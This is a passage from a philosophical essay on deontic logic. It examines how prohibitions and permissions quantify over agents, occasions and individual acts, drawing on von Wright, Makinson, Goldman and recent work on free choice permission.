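where a ranges over people and o over occasions in the room. Applied to the visitor with the worry beads and the moment when he fingered them, it gives "it is forbidden that he smoke at that moment". The beads don't come into it, and the result would be the same if he had been asleep. If he had lit a cigarette instead, he would have done exactly what this sentence forbids. And in the acceptable alternatives we have to look only for the visitor, not for the fingering of the beads.

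Von Wright allowed two readings of the brackets. On the "achievement" reading, p describes a state or event that the agent brings about, as in "Ann causes the door to be open." On the "process" reading, p is a verb, as in "Ann is opening the door." The process reading suits the smoking ban better because a smoker need not produce any lasting result.

A rule with variables for agents and occasions can be general in two independent ways. In *The Analysis of Norms*, the fifth chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright compared the jurists William Blackstone and John Austin. Blackstone seems to have held that a law differs from a particular command because it obliges a whole class of persons. Austin, by contrast, focused on occasions. If a sovereign orders the entire community to go into mourning after a public calamity, Austin would scarcely call the order a rule, but he would call it a rule if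 a master told one servant always to rise at a certain hour. Von Wright agreed with Austin about the word "rule", and called a prescription "eminently general" if it is general in both ways. Hilpinen and McNamara cite Austin as an early advocate of quantifying over acts, and he did write of "acts or forbearances of a class". But the servant's rule is general because it applies every morning, and a variable for mornings captures this as well as a variable for acts of getting up.

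### Occasions and omissions

Von Wright admitted in a note that the notion of an occasion is vague, but he saw nothing objectionable in that. He wrote that one could make it more precise by limiting an occasion to the time span of a single action. An agent could then do two things on the same occasion only by doing them at the same time.

*Act and Ability* had already stated more exactly what an occasion must provide. An act that changes something needs two successive occasions, one before the change and one after it. The first occasion is an opportunity to close a window only if the window is open and will not close by itself. The agent also needs the ability, which he has if he knows how to perform the act and normally succeeds.

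An agent omits p on an occasion, in the widest sense, if he could have done p then and did not. In the notation of 1981, with M for "can", this is

M[p](a,o) ∧ ¬[p](a,o)

The definition covers countless things that the agent never thinks of. In ordinary speech, people mostly say "omit" when the agent had a reason or a duty to act. Von Wright noted that they call such an omission neglect, or forbearance if the agent decided on it.

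He wrote [¬p](a,o) for "a omits p on o", which is stronger than ¬[p](a,o), "a does not do p on o". Suppose Ann sits in the waiting room with cigarettes in her bag, beside an unconscious man on a trolley. Neither smokes, but only Ann omits to smoke, because only she is able to smoke. The ban must be about not smoking rather than omitting to smoke. If it demanded an omission in every acceptable alternative, it would be obligatory that the unconscious man be able to smoke. The notation can also describe the man who smokes at nine and sits quietly at ten, because the two statements about him now refer to different occasions. The 1951 system could not describe him.

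The ban's requirements for a person depend on what he is already doing. *The Analysis of Norms* explains that "Smoking prohibited" orders someone who is smoking to stop and forbids someone who is not smoking to start. A visitor who walks in with a lit cigarette must therefore act to comply, while the visitor with the beads can carry on as before.

Duties depend on opportunity in a way that bans do not. Nobody can shut a window that is already shut, so an order to shut the window applies only when it is open. Von Wright called this requirement the order's condition of application and pointed out that it usually goes unstated.

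Failed attempts are harder to classify. In *Act and Ability*, von Wright chose to count an unsuccessful attempt at something within the agent's ability as a forbearance, though he granted that the notion could be defined differently. On his definition, a club member who tries to pay her fee on the last day but mistypes the account number has forborne to pay. A treasurer who wants to distinguish her from a member who never tried needs a third category between doing and forbearing, an option von Wright also considered.

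### Fees, adultery, traffic and mussels

Makinson discussed several rules besides the smoking ban, mostly in English and sometimes in Hintikka's notation for acts. In terms of agents and occasions, they come out like this, with C(a,o) for conditions that the rule leaves unstated:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Members must pay the fee by a certain date | ∀a(member(a) → O∃o(o is before the date ∧ [pay](a,o))) |
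| Nobody may commit adultery | ∀a∀oF[commit adultery](a,o) |
| One must drive on the right | ∀a∀oO([drive](a,o) → [drive on the right](a,o)) |
| One may eat mussels | ∀a∀oP[eat mussels](a,o) |
| Women may drive in Oman | ∀a∀o((woman(a) ∧ C(a,o)) → P[drive](a,o)) |

In the rule about the fee, "some occasion" stands inside the operator, so there is no particular moment at which a member must pay. *The Analysis of Norms* treats deadlines differently. A stranger who must report to the police within a week can go at any time that week, but von Wright regarded the whole week as one occasion made up of shorter ones. On this treatment, the rule about the fee needs only the name of a long occasion, not a quantifier over occasions. The duty to file an annual tax return, however, is general with regard to occasions because it recurs every year.

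The traffic rule is easy to get wrong. "Whenever one drives, one must drive on the right" suggests

∀a∀o([drive](a,o) → O[drive on the right](a,o))

If Ann is driving at nine, this formula makes it obligatory that she drive on the right then. She therefore drives at nine in every acceptable alternative, and would have done wrong by staying at home. One could avoid this by admitting only alternatives in which she is already on the road, but it is simpler to put O in front of the whole conditional, as in the table. The rule is then equivalent to a ban on driving anywhere but on the right. Makinson used the example to show, correctly, that a universal duty need not be worded negatively, but the formula is still a prohibition.

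He reads his examples of permission as beginning with "every". If a society of vegetarians declares that it is morally permissible to eat mussels, it means that anybody may eat them at any time. A traveller who learns that women may drive in Oman (the example dates from 1981) will understand that a woman needs various papers and perhaps has to meet other, unlisted conditions. Such conditions can be so hard to meet that in practice the permission means little more than "some women may sometimes drive".

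Makinson's second thesis, independent of his complaint about acts, is that no fixed pattern of quantifiers fits all duties or all permissions. The fee and the traffic rule support this for duties. He holds that permissions are usually universal but often have hidden conditions. This is harder to test, because adding enough conditions makes any permission universal. If only doctors may use a car park, and only on Sundays, it is still true that everyone who is a doctor and arrives on a Sunday may park there. The formula is correct, but someone who hears only that parking is permitted there will be badly misled.

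### Forty seats

The formula for mussels gives a permission to each person on each occasion. It does not follow that everyone may use the permission together. For Casa Paco, Hilpinen and McNamara's restaurant with 40 seats, and any given evening o,

∀aP[dine](a,o)

is true, whereas P∀a[dine](a,o) is false.

Suppose the town has 41 inhabitants. There are 41 ways to choose 40 of them for dinner, and each leaves out a different person. If these are the acceptable alternatives, every inhabitant dines in 40 of them and is therefore permitted to dine, but no alternative has all 41 dining together. With the smoking ban, what held for each person also held for everyone together. A permission differs because it needs only one suitable alternative, and different people may need different ones. The survey connects this with the tragedy of the commons, in which people each do what they take to be permitted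 and together produce an unacceptable result.

The same thing can happen with one person and several occasions. A patient may take a painkiller at any hour of the day, but not at every hour. If o ranges over hours, ∀oP[take a tablet](a,o) is true and P∀o[take a tablet](a,o) is false.

Permitting everyone to dine at the restaurant doesn't help the forty-first guest, who finds it full. We could treat a free seat as an unstated condition, like the papers in Oman, so that every person may dine on every occasion when there is a free seat. This works as long as the guests arrive one after another. If two of them reach the last free seat at the same moment, each satisfies the condition, but the permission doesn't extend to both.

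### For whom is the rule?

Von Wright had doubts about formulas like ∀a∀oO[p](a,o), where the quantifiers stand outside the operator. He accepted O∀a∀o[p](a,o), "it ought to be the case that everybody always does p", because "everybody always does p" is a complete statement. But [p](a,o) with variables for the agent and the occasion is neither true nor false, and he did not find it obvious that a deontic operator makes sense, or keeps its meaning, in front of such an expression.

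He suspected that such a formula is an attempt to say that a lawgiver has addressed a norm to all agents for all occasions. To express this directly, he suggested a relation R between an agent, an occasion and a norm. If A is a kind of act, R(a,o,OA) means that the norm making A obligatory applies to agent a on occasion o. The hospital's sign would be

∀a∀oR(a,o,F smoking)

"Forbidden" applies to smoking, a kind of act, as it did in 1951, but no deontic operator now has a variable inside it. The quantifiers range only over the people and occasions for which the norm holds. Von Wright proposed this tentatively, remarking that it was not easy to tell how to express the universality of a norm properly.

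He held that ∀a∀oR(a,o,OA) and the corresponding statement about what ought to be the case are, by themselves, unrelated. Some end may require all agents always to do a certain thing even though nobody has issued a norm requiring it. A lawgiver may also issue such a norm without needing everyone to obey it for any particular end.

The doubt about quantifying in can be answered fairly well when the variables stand for people. Lokhorst's definition of "ought to pay" as a predicate of persons gives the incomplete sentence a precise meaning if we can identify the same person in every alternative. *Simple Quantified Deontic Logic* (2023), a conference paper, argues that we can, because acceptable alternatives are ways the actual world could go now or in the near future, rather than utopias, and so contain the same individuals as the actual world.

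The paper uses this to answer an objection by the philosopher James Forrester. Suppose that Jane ought to help all the children on a list, and Tomas is on it. Forrester denied that Jane therefore ought to help Tomas, since his name might be missing from the list in the alternatives where she helps everyone on it. The paper follows the logician Lou Goble in letting "the list" refer in every alternative to the list as it actually is, which makes the inference valid. But because the paper assumes a fixed stock of individuals, it has to deny that anyone has duties to remote posterity. A hospital sign that may hang for thirty years raises a similar problem, since some future visitors have not yet been born. For them, F∃a∃o[smoke](a,o), with both quantifiers inside the scope of F, is the safer formula, and von Wright's doubt does not apply to it either.

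If occasions are times and places, they are as easy to identify as people. Friday at nine in the waiting room is the same occasion whatever anyone does there. But if an occasion includes all its circumstances, such as the window being open, then an alternative in which somebody has already shut the window doesn't contain that occasion. So when quantifying in, it is better to let o stand for just the time and place, and to state the other circumstances as a separate condition.

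Even if formulas with F outside make sense, R can express something that they cannot. *The Analysis of Norms* gives the example "Children under 12 must not work the lift". For every child, it is forbidden that the child work the lift, whether the building's owner has addressed the rule to the children or to their parents. R specifies which group the rule is addressed to.

A similar choice arises when the captain of an overloaded boat says "Someone ought to leave the boat." Von Wright suggested that the captain may be ordering himself to see to it that somebody disembarks, or may be addressing the passengers as a collective agent. The passengers might then decide that the heaviest of them must go. "It ought to be that someone leaves" fits both cases, but the agent in R differs.

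R lacks a connection with conduct. Suppose the norm against smoking applies to Ann at nine, and she smokes a pipe at nine. We can conclude that she broke the norm only if we add the principle that a norm against a kind of act covers the narrower kinds included in it. The operator F does not need this principle, because if Ann does not smoke in any acceptable alternative, she does not smoke a pipe in any of them either.

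### Two windows, two withdrawals

[p](a,o) is true whether agent a does one act of kind p on occasion o or several. If Ann opens two windows at nine, one with each hand, "Ann opens a window at nine" is true, as it would be if she had opened only one. Von Wright required that the name of an act mention its kind, but "the opening of a window by Ann at nine" still fails to pick out one act. Shorter occasions don't help, since she opens both windows at once. We could distinguish opening the left window from opening the right one, but this amounts to dividing the kind until only one act falls under it.

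For a ban, none of this matters much. A visitor who smokes two cigarettes at once breaks the rule as surely as one who smokes a single cigarette, unless there is a fine for each cigarette. But some rules count acts. Consider a bank that allows each customer one withdrawal a day. If the occasion is a day, "Ann makes a withdrawal on this occasion" is true whether she makes one or five. With shorter occasions, we could forbid her to make withdrawals on two different occasions in the same day:

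∀aF∃o∃o′(o ≠ o′ ∧ same day(o,o′) ∧ [withdraw](a,o) ∧ [withdraw](a,o′))

Suppose the occasions are minutes, and Ann withdraws money ten seconds after nine and again thirty seconds later. Both withdrawals fall in the same minute, so she complies with the formula but breaks the rule. If the occasions are ten seconds long instead, a single withdrawal that takes a minute and a half spans at least nine of them, and it may count as several unless we decide on which one it takes place. Von Wright's suggestion of limiting an occasion to the time-span of one action would avoid both errors when the withdrawals follow one another. But to divide the day this way, we must already know where one withdrawal ends and the next begins, so the occasions no longer replace individual acts. Two simultaneous withdrawals, one by card and one by telephone, would also still count as one.

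It is better to keep people and days outside the operator and to let acts in on the inside:

∀a∀dF∃x∃y(x ≠ y ∧ W(x,a,d) ∧ W(y,a,d))

Here W(x,a,d) means that x is a withdrawal by customer a on day d. The formula forbids there to be two such acts. It doesn't forbid any particular act that Ann has performed to be a withdrawal, so Makinson's objection about the worry beads doesn't apply. He was right to replace Hintikka's acts with people and occasions, but a rule with a numerical limit may need individual acts as well.

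A rule-maker can sometimes avoid the difficulty by counting something other than acts. A bank can limit how much money a customer takes out in a day, regardless of the number of withdrawals. Makinson mentions an estuary regulation that lets people gather and eat as many oysters as they like but not take any away. If the authorities later set a limit of twenty, they would probably count oysters rather than acts of eating, so a man who swallowed two at once would have used up two of his twenty.

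Rules about how to do something raise a similar problem. Von Wright distinguished the way an agent does something, meaning another action by which he does it, from the mode, such as quickly or silently. Turning a key is one way of opening a door. Suppose a rule forbids opening the front door with a key, because the lock is fragile and there is a button to press. "Ann opens the front door at nine and turns a key at nine" can be true even if Ann doesn't break the rule, because she might press the button with one hand and unlock a cupboard with the other.

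Ways of acting lead to the same confusion. If Ann eases a window open while she slams a drawer shut, we can't say either that she is acting gently on that occasion or that she isn't, because "gently" describes what she does to the window. We can treat "opening a window gently" as a separate kind of act, but then we must add a rule that whoever opens a window gently opens a window. If we use a variable for acts, as Davidson does, we don't need that rule.

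### How long is an occasion?

Suppose a visitor smokes in the waiting room from 9:00 to 9:05. He smokes on five occasions if occasions are minutes, and on three hundred if they are seconds. The choice of unit doesn't affect whether he broke the rule, but it does affect how many times he broke it, and therefore any penalty that depends on the number of breaches.

Omissions are even harder to divide. In von Wright's example, a person could have opened a window at any time during the morning but never did. The occasion for this omission was the whole morning. If he opened a door at 11:15, he was also omitting to open the window at 11:15, and von Wright identifies this "bit" of the longer omission with the opening of the door. The morning therefore contains one omission or many, depending on how we divide it. If the person's duty was only to open the window at some time that morning, the omission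 at 11:15 was not yet a breach.

Some acts take too long to fit within a short occasion. If each occasion lasts one second and a payment takes two minutes, there is no occasion on which the customer pays.

Applying a rule that ranges over occasions also requires deciding when an act takes place. Hilpinen's *On States, Actions, Omissions and Norms* introduces this problem through the fictional detective Nero Wolfe, who guesses that the average murder takes ten or fifteen seconds and adds that in a slow poisoning the death is lingering but the act of murder is usually brief. Suppose a truce forbids all killing from Monday to Friday, and a man poisons his enemy's wine on Sunday evening. The enemy drinks it at once and dies on Wednesday. If the killing took place when the man poured the poison, he killed nobody during the truce, but if it lasted until his enemy died, most of it fell within the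 truce. We can't tell whether he violated ∀a∀oF[kill](a,o), with o ranging over the days of the truce, until we decide when the killing took place.

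## Can an individual act be forbidden in its own right?

Asking whether the poisoner broke the truce means asking whether one particular act, what he did on Sunday evening, was forbidden. People often make such judgments after somebody has acted, as when they say that a tackle was a foul or that a sale was illegal. None of the formulas so far expresses such a judgment. In Hintikka's F(Sx), what is forbidden is for an act to be of a certain kind, and in F[smoke](a,o), it is for a person to do something at a certain time. The analysis that Makinson left aside does apply "forbidden" to acts themselves: "for every act x, if x is of kind C, then x is forbidden". Von Wright's *On the Logic of Norms and Actions* (1981), the essay that introduced [p](a,o), also explains what it is for a single act to be forbidden.

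In this essay, as in 1951, norms attach to kinds of act, and FA means that kind A is forbidden. [A]x means that the individual act x is of kind A, and [F]x that x is itself a forbidden act. Von Wright connects the two uses of F with a definition:

[F]x if and only if ∃X([X]x ∧ FX)

According to von Wright, no individual act is forbidden in its own right. On his view, permissions and prohibitions range over kinds of act, so an act is forbidden if and only if it falls under some forbidden kind. His reason is that we can't call an act forbidden until we have said what it was, for example a theft or a murder. Likewise, he says nobody can pick out an act merely as a case of "doing the permitted".

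### From kinds to acts and back

If smoking is forbidden, every act of smoking is a forbidden act, because smoking is itself a forbidden kind under which the act falls:

FA → ∀x([A]x → [F]x)

Every act of kind A can be forbidden without kind A itself being forbidden, as von Wright points out, because each act may fall under some other forbidden kind, and not necessarily the same one each time. Suppose a park has no rule about kites but forbids flying anything over the road or after dark. If the only two kites flown there one summer are flown over the road and at midnight, then every act of kite-flying in the park that summer is forbidden, even though the park does not forbid kite-flying itself.

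The converse also fails if nobody flies a kite, since "every act of kite-flying is forbidden" is then true simply because there are no such acts. The formula that Makinson left aside therefore can't serve as an analysis of prohibition. Like Hintikka's formula, it would make smoking forbidden in a hospital that allows smoking but where nobody happens to smoke. The formula can still follow from a prohibition without causing this problem.

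An act is permitted in the weak sense if none of the kinds it falls under is forbidden. For strong permission, von Wright also requires that it fall under an expressly permitted kind:

[P]x if and only if ∀X([X]x → ¬FX) ∧ ∃X([X]x ∧ PX)

An act is forbidden if it falls under any forbidden kind, even if it also falls under permitted ones. Showing that an act was permitted therefore requires checking every kind it falls under. For example, if a visitor lights a cigarette where smoking is permitted, but does so beside an oxygen cylinder, where naked flames are forbidden, the act is forbidden.

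The definition has an odd result for duties. Suppose a porter has orders to unlock the ward at six, but nobody has expressly permitted him to. His unlocking it is obligatory and not forbidden, but it isn't permitted in the strong sense. To avoid this, we would have to count every order as a permission too.

### Two gates and a fence

Von Wright's main example is a garden with two gates and a low fence. Visitors may not jump the fence, because there are flowers at its foot. A man enters through gate 1. Let x be his entering and C the kind "jumping the fence". Von Wright writes [¬C]x for "x lacks C", which means that x is not a jump over the fence but could have been. This is stronger than ¬[C]x, which means only that x is not a jump over the fence. The number seven, for example, is not red, but it doesn't lack redness, because no number could be red.

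Because x lacks C, x also counts as an omission to jump the fence. This omission was obligatory, though the entering itself was not. But if the man has orders to enter through gate 1, he is forbidden to use either gate 2 or the fence, and his entering is obligatory because it is an act of passing through gate 1.

| How he enters | Only jumping the fence is forbidden | He must enter through gate 1 |
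|---|---|---|
| Through gate 1 | not forbidden | obligatory |
| Through gate 2 | not forbidden | forbidden |
| Over the fence | forbidden | forbidden |

If a man is ordered to enter through gate 1 and finds it locked, he can't conclude from his orders that he must get in some other way. Von Wright therefore rejects the inference from "he must do something that is both A and B" to "he must do something that is A", which standard deontic logic accepts.

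The phrase "could have been" raises Makinson's problem about identity again. An entering of the garden could have been a jump over the fence, but a passing through gate 1 could not. Von Wright prefers to say that the entering and the passing are the same act, picked out by different properties, so it is unclear whether that act lacks C.

Another of von Wright's examples suggests a solution. A child who should be studying reads a novel instead, and von Wright says that the reading lacks the property of being study because an action by that agent on that occasion could have had this property. This test depends on what the child could have done that afternoon, not on what the reading could have been. The fingering of the worry beads likewise lacks the property of being smoking, since the visitor could have smoked at that moment. We need to consider only the agent and the occasion, so the identity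 of the act no longer causes trouble.

### Jephthah's vow

One act can be both obligatory and forbidden. In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows that if God grants him victory, he will sacrifice whatever first comes out of his house to meet him, and his daughter comes out first. Von Wright says that the sacrifice would have been obligatory as the fulfilment of a promise to the Lord and forbidden as homicide. An act is obligatory if it falls under a kind that it is forbidden to omit, so [O]x and [F]x can both be true, each because of a different kind that x falls under.

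Jephthah would not have resolved the conflict by sparing his daughter. Von Wright's variable x also ranges over omissions, and this omission would have been forbidden as the breaking of a promise and obligatory as refraining from homicide. The definitions describe his predicament correctly but do not determine what he should do. The semantics of acceptable alternatives cannot describe the omission as both forbidden and obligatory, because no sentence is true in all of the alternatives and in none of them.

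Von Wright holds that a rational lawgiver will not require A and forbid B if every act of kind A is also of kind B. The rules "keep your promises" and "do not kill" pass this test, since people can keep most promises without killing anyone. A special rule requiring Jephthah to fulfil his vow would fail it if killing were also forbidden, because he could fulfil the vow only by killing his daughter. Two general rules can therefore be compatible and still conflict in a single act.

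### When a running-over becomes a killing

An act falls under many kinds, and we use one of them to pick it out. Von Wright calls this kind the act's essential property, though he adds that the choice depends largely on what interests us about the act. For example, someone opens a door by pressing a button and pulling, and cool air flows in. If we pick out his act as the opening of the door, it is also a case of pressing a button, because of how he did it, and of cooling the room and perhaps giving himself a cold, because of its consequences. Convention can add further properties, as when someone gives a signal by waving his arms.

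Whether a rule applies to an act often depends on the act's further properties. If a man spat, for example, we may ask whether he insulted somebody by doing so. If a child is told to stay at home and study as a punishment and then reads a book, it matters whether the book is for school.

By von Wright's definition, an act can become forbidden after it is done, because some of its consequences come later. In his example, a driver runs over a man, who is badly injured and dies soon afterwards. If a court finds that the driver's act caused the death, his running over the man was a killing. Von Wright says that the act then acquires a property it did not have at first. If the only relevant rule forbids killing, the act was not forbidden when the driver did it, but became forbidden when the victim died.

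We could also say that the act was a killing from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action mentions the similar case of a man who "married his widow", which is odd to say but true, since he married the woman who later became his widow. This account seems better to me because it doesn't require a finished act to change its status. But on either account, nobody can tell whether the driver broke a ban on killing until it is clear whether the victim will survive.

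If the poisoner's pouring of the poison and his killing of his enemy are likewise one act, he did not break the truce.

### One act or several?

Philosophers disagree about whether the pouring and the killing are one act. Pfeifer's *Actions and Other Events* (1989) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm, operates a pump, replenishes a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Anscombe held that he performs one action, which has four descriptions. Donald Davidson gave the same answer about a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Von Wright also holds that the driver did only one thing, although he treats running over and killing as different kinds of act.

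Alvin Goldman's *Action and Crime* (1994) argues that each individual act is an instance of exactly one property, so when someone poisons a household by moving his arm, the moving and the poisoning are different acts. One of his arguments relies on the principle that identical things share all their properties. In his example, Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. His playing caused Molly to wake, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep caused her to wake. If so, the playing and the putting to sleep are different acts.

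The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Goldman criticises, defends the one-act view. He argued that some such statements are true and merely sound odd, because the predicate repeats information already in the subject. Goldman replies that "Molly's waking up" repeats nothing in "Ned's putting Dolly to sleep". I think Goldman is right, so the one-act view needs another explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, on which the truth of a causal statement can depend on how we describe the act, but notes that it is controversial.

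Goldman's view seems to imply that if John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, he performs several kissings. Goldman answers that only one of these acts is an instance of precisely the kind "kissing", while the others are instances of narrower kinds, such as "kissing tenderly", so John kisses Mary only once. On this view, a bank that allows one withdrawal a day would have to count only acts of precisely the kind "withdrawal". Otherwise, a customer who withdrew money once by card would exceed the limit, because she would have made both a withdrawal and a withdrawal by card.

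On both views, the man at the pump did something forbidden, but the views differ on which act was forbidden. On Anscombe's view, his arm movement was a forbidden act because it was a poisoning. On Goldman's view, the arm movement and the poisoning are separate acts, and the ban on poisoning covers only the second.

If each act has just one kind, von Wright's definition reduces to "an act is forbidden if its kind is forbidden". Jephthah's sacrifice is then two acts, an obligatory act of keeping a vow and a forbidden act of killing, and no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The visitor beside the oxygen cylinder likewise performs a permitted act of smoking and a forbidden act of lighting a flame, so every act of a permitted kind is permitted after all.

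Goldman also distinguishes being an instance of a property from merely having it, so whether a rule covers an act can depend on how the rule is worded. The pouring of the poison is not an instance of killing, but it has the property of causing a death. A rule against killing would not cover the pouring, whereas a rule against acts that cause death would.

The number of acts may also seem to matter for punishment. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a New Jersey woman found guilty of shooting her boyfriend. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possession of a deadly weapon, and another seven for possession of a deadly weapon with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possessions could be distinct crimes if they were not distinct acts.

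Goldman says that his view helps with the legal notion of an offence, and the answer here is simple on that view, since the two possessions are two acts. But we can also answer Beardsley with von Wright's definition. If we count a breach for each forbidden kind an act falls under, one possession can be two breaches. Whether a court should punish both is a question about the law, and we can't answer it by counting acts.

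In *Acts and Embodiment*, Kit Fine (2022) treats the kind as part of the act. On his theory, Smith's killing of Jones is his act of shooting "under the description" of being a killing, a new object composed of the shooting and the property of being a killing. The killing is distinct from the shooting, but it exists only if the shooting has that property, and it occurs at the same time as the shooting. Similarly, the poisoner's killing and his pouring are different acts, but both took place on Sunday. So even if there are two acts, it doesn't follow that he killed anyone during the truce. If the parties want the truce to cover him, they should forbid causing a death that occurs between Monday and Friday.

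### Back in the waiting room

Von Wright's position avoids Makinson's objection because he quantifies over individual acts only when he draws consequences from a rule, not in the rule itself. If smoking is forbidden in the strict hospital, it follows only that the visitor's fingering of his beads was forbidden if it was a case of smoking, which it wasn't. The nurse in the easy-going hospital denies that smoking is forbidden. The claim she denies doesn't begin with "every act", so her answer gives the visitor no reason to ask which acts are exempt. It also makes no difference whether anyone has ever smoked there.

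But he still needs agents and occasions, since a norm may hold only for certain people at certain times. His definition of [F]x leaves this out. Suppose an adult works the lift in a building where children under 12 must not do so. If the forbidden kind is "working the lift", the adult's act falls under it and is therefore forbidden. We could narrow the kind to "working the lift while under 12", but this merely puts the agent into the description of the kind. It is clearer to use von Wright's own relation R, which says for whom and when a norm holds. If x is an act of agent a on occasion o, then

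[F]x if and only if ∃X([X]x ∧ R(a,o,FX))

The adult's act is no longer forbidden, whereas any act of smoking by the visitor with the beads would have been.

A later system, from Lokhorst's *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic* (1996), applies "forbidden" directly to acts, without defining it through kinds of act. It treats "forbidden" and "permitted" as ordinary predicates and names each act by its agent and effect, as in "Ann's bringing about the use of the copier". Lokhorst reports that von Wright had given up such predicates because he could not see how to express one permission inside another. Lokhorst's system can express "Ann is permitted to permit Ben to use the copier" because Ann's permitting is also a named act.

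This comes closest to making an act forbidden in its own right. But the name for Ann's use of the copier specifies no time, and it must refer to something even if she never uses the copier. It therefore seems to represent a person paired with a kind of act, rather than a particular act. To forbid everyone to use the copier, one writes that for every person x, x's use of the copier is forbidden, so the quantifier ranges over agents.

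## Does permission for a kind of act cover every act of that kind?

Under von Wright's definition, permission for a kind of act does not cover every act of that kind. A visitor who lights a cigarette where smoking is permitted still does something forbidden if he is next to an oxygen cylinder. Many later logics of action count a kind of act as permitted only if every act of that kind is acceptable. The main reason for this requirement concerns the word "or".

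### Work or relax

If an employer says "You may work or relax", the employee has permission to work and also permission to relax, and the choice is hers. The example is von Wright's, and logicians call the pattern free choice permission. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, write it as follows:

P(A or B) → (PA and PB)

"Work or relax" is permitted under the weaker reading-room law of 1951 if at least one of the two is permitted. This law also holds in the semantics of acceptable alternatives.

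Adding free choice to that semantics has the absurd result that any permission permits everything. Suppose a guest may order soup. Then in some acceptable alternative she orders soup, and therefore orders soup or leaves without paying. So she may order soup or leave without paying, and by free choice she may leave without paying. Governatori and Rotolo show that the same problem arises in every system, including standard deontic logic, where whatever follows logically from something permitted is also permitted.

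The step from "soup" to "soup or leaving without paying" is at least as suspect here as free choice. Bentzen (2014), in *Action Type Deontic Logic*, imagines an employer who tells an employee that she may work through July. In August he reveals that she had been allowed to work or take a vacation, and explains that he only wanted to be as precise as possible. Nobody would accept this excuse, because a permission to do either of two things gives her more than a permission to do one.

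If "permitted" means that every act of the kind is acceptable, free choice is valid and the absurd result no longer follows. Every act of working or relaxing is acceptable if and only if every act of working is acceptable and every act of relaxing is too. If every act of ordering soup is acceptable, that implies nothing about leaving without paying.

### Drinking, driving and parking

Krister Segerberg built a deontic action logic on this definition. Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Deontic Action Logics*, restate it and work out its algebra. The language has names for basic actions, such as "driving", and three ways of combining them:

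- α ⊔ β is the free choice between α and β.
- α ⊓ β is doing both in parallel.
- ᾱ is the complement of α, which covers everything except α.

There is also an impossible action, 0, and a universal action, 1. P and F apply only to actions, as in 1951, and produce formulas that can be combined with "and", "or" and "not".

A model consists of a set E of "realizations" of actions and two subsets of E, the permitted realizations and the forbidden ones. No realization is both permitted and forbidden, but some may be neither. Each action stands for a set of realizations. P(α) is true if all realizations of α are permitted, and F(α) is true if all of them are forbidden.

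Areces and colleagues illustrate this with an example about drivers, in which they treat parking as the complement of driving. Four realizations are enough to rebuild the example. The two columns on the right describe a lenient traffic code and one with no rule about drinking in a parked car.

| Realization | Lenient code | Silent code |
|---|---|---|
| driving sober | permitted | permitted |
| driving while drinking | forbidden | forbidden |
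| parking sober | permitted | permitted |
| parking while drinking | permitted | neither |

F(drinking ⊓ driving) is true under both codes, since the only realization of drinking and driving together is forbidden. P(drinking ⊓ parking) is true under the lenient code and false under the silent one. But F(drinking ⊓ parking) is false under both, so in this logic "not permitted" doesn't mean "forbidden".

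Driving has two realizations, one permitted and one forbidden, so P(driving) and F(driving) are both false, although motorists would say that driving is permitted. In the logic, driving without drinking is permitted. Permission for a kind of act extends to any narrower kind, so if driving were permitted, driving while drinking would be too.

Under an axiom of the logic, an action is both permitted and forbidden only if it is impossible, meaning that it has no realizations. E must therefore consist of possible ways of acting, not just the acts that people actually perform. Otherwise, smoking would be both permitted and forbidden in a hospital where nobody smokes. Hintikka's quantifier over actual acts has a similar problem.

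### Too strict for pears

The definition makes permissions very hard to give. Bentzen reports an objection that the logician Frank Veltman raised against a similar system by Ron van der Meyden. There are many ways to eat a pear, and in some of them the eater kills somebody at the same time. Killing is forbidden, so those ways aren't acceptable, and under such a definition eating pears is not permitted.

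Von Wright's smoking compartment, where a passenger may smoke or refrain, raises a bigger problem. If every realization of smoking and every realization of not smoking is permitted, then every realization of any action is permitted, including theft. No act could then be indifferent in a place where something else is forbidden. Areces and colleagues construct variants of the logic in which an action and its complement need not exhaust the possibilities. In these variants it no longer follows that every action is permitted, but it still follows that a passenger may steal while smoking, because that theft is also a realization of smoking.

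The definition also gives the wrong result for limited supplies. Under it, a child who may take an apple and may take a pear may take both. By the same inference, everyone may enter the 40-seat restaurant at once.

One could reply that permissions carry unstated conditions, so that "you may eat a pear" is short for "you may eat a pear without killing anybody". The conditions would also have to rule out stealing the pear, throwing the core at a waiter, and so on without end, so the only way to cover them all is to say "in any way that isn't otherwise forbidden". This is close to von Wright's position, on which a permission to eat pears leaves other prohibitions in force. People also treat permissions this way in practice.

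### The open reading

The strict definition has defenders all the same. Albert Anglberger, Norbert Gratzl and Olivier Roy adopted what they call the open reading of permission. Boarding a plane is a kind of act with many instances, through different gates and at different times, and on this reading "you may board" means that each of them is acceptable. (Governatori and Rotolo describe the open reading as requiring only one acceptable instance. This must be a slip, since they add that such permissions state sufficient conditions for acting rationally, and one acceptable instance can't make the kind sufficient.)

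Anglberger and his co-authors then define obligation as the weakest permission, the widest kind of act whose instances are all acceptable. Under the lenient traffic code, that kind is "anything but drinking while driving", so the only obligation is not to drink while driving. If the code also banned phoning while driving, the only obligation would be to do neither.

Governatori and Rotolo object that we often need to speak of single obligations. Suppose a company counts as a corporation if it has a certain list of duties, and as a partnership if it has two of those duties. If only the whole list counts as an obligation in a logic, we can't use that logic to apply the rule about partnerships. They grant that this limitation doesn't matter when we only need to check whether somebody complied.

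They also doubt free choice itself. At a dinner party, etiquette allows a guest to eat or talk, but forbids talking while eating. By free choice, the first rule implies that she may eat and that she may talk. As soon as she starts to eat, talking is both permitted and forbidden, and she can avoid the conflict only by doing neither. A defender of Segerberg's logic would deny that etiquette allows her to eat or talk, because "eat or talk" covers doing both at once. The defender would say instead that she may eat without talking or talk without eating, which is accurate but differs from the rule in the etiquette book.

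Governatori and Rotolo prefer to keep the book's wording and put a guard on the inference. They write a subscript s for strong permission and w for weak permission:

- (Pₛ(A or B) and O not-A) → PₛB
- (Pₛ(A or B) and P𝓌A and P𝓌B) → (PₛA and PₛB)

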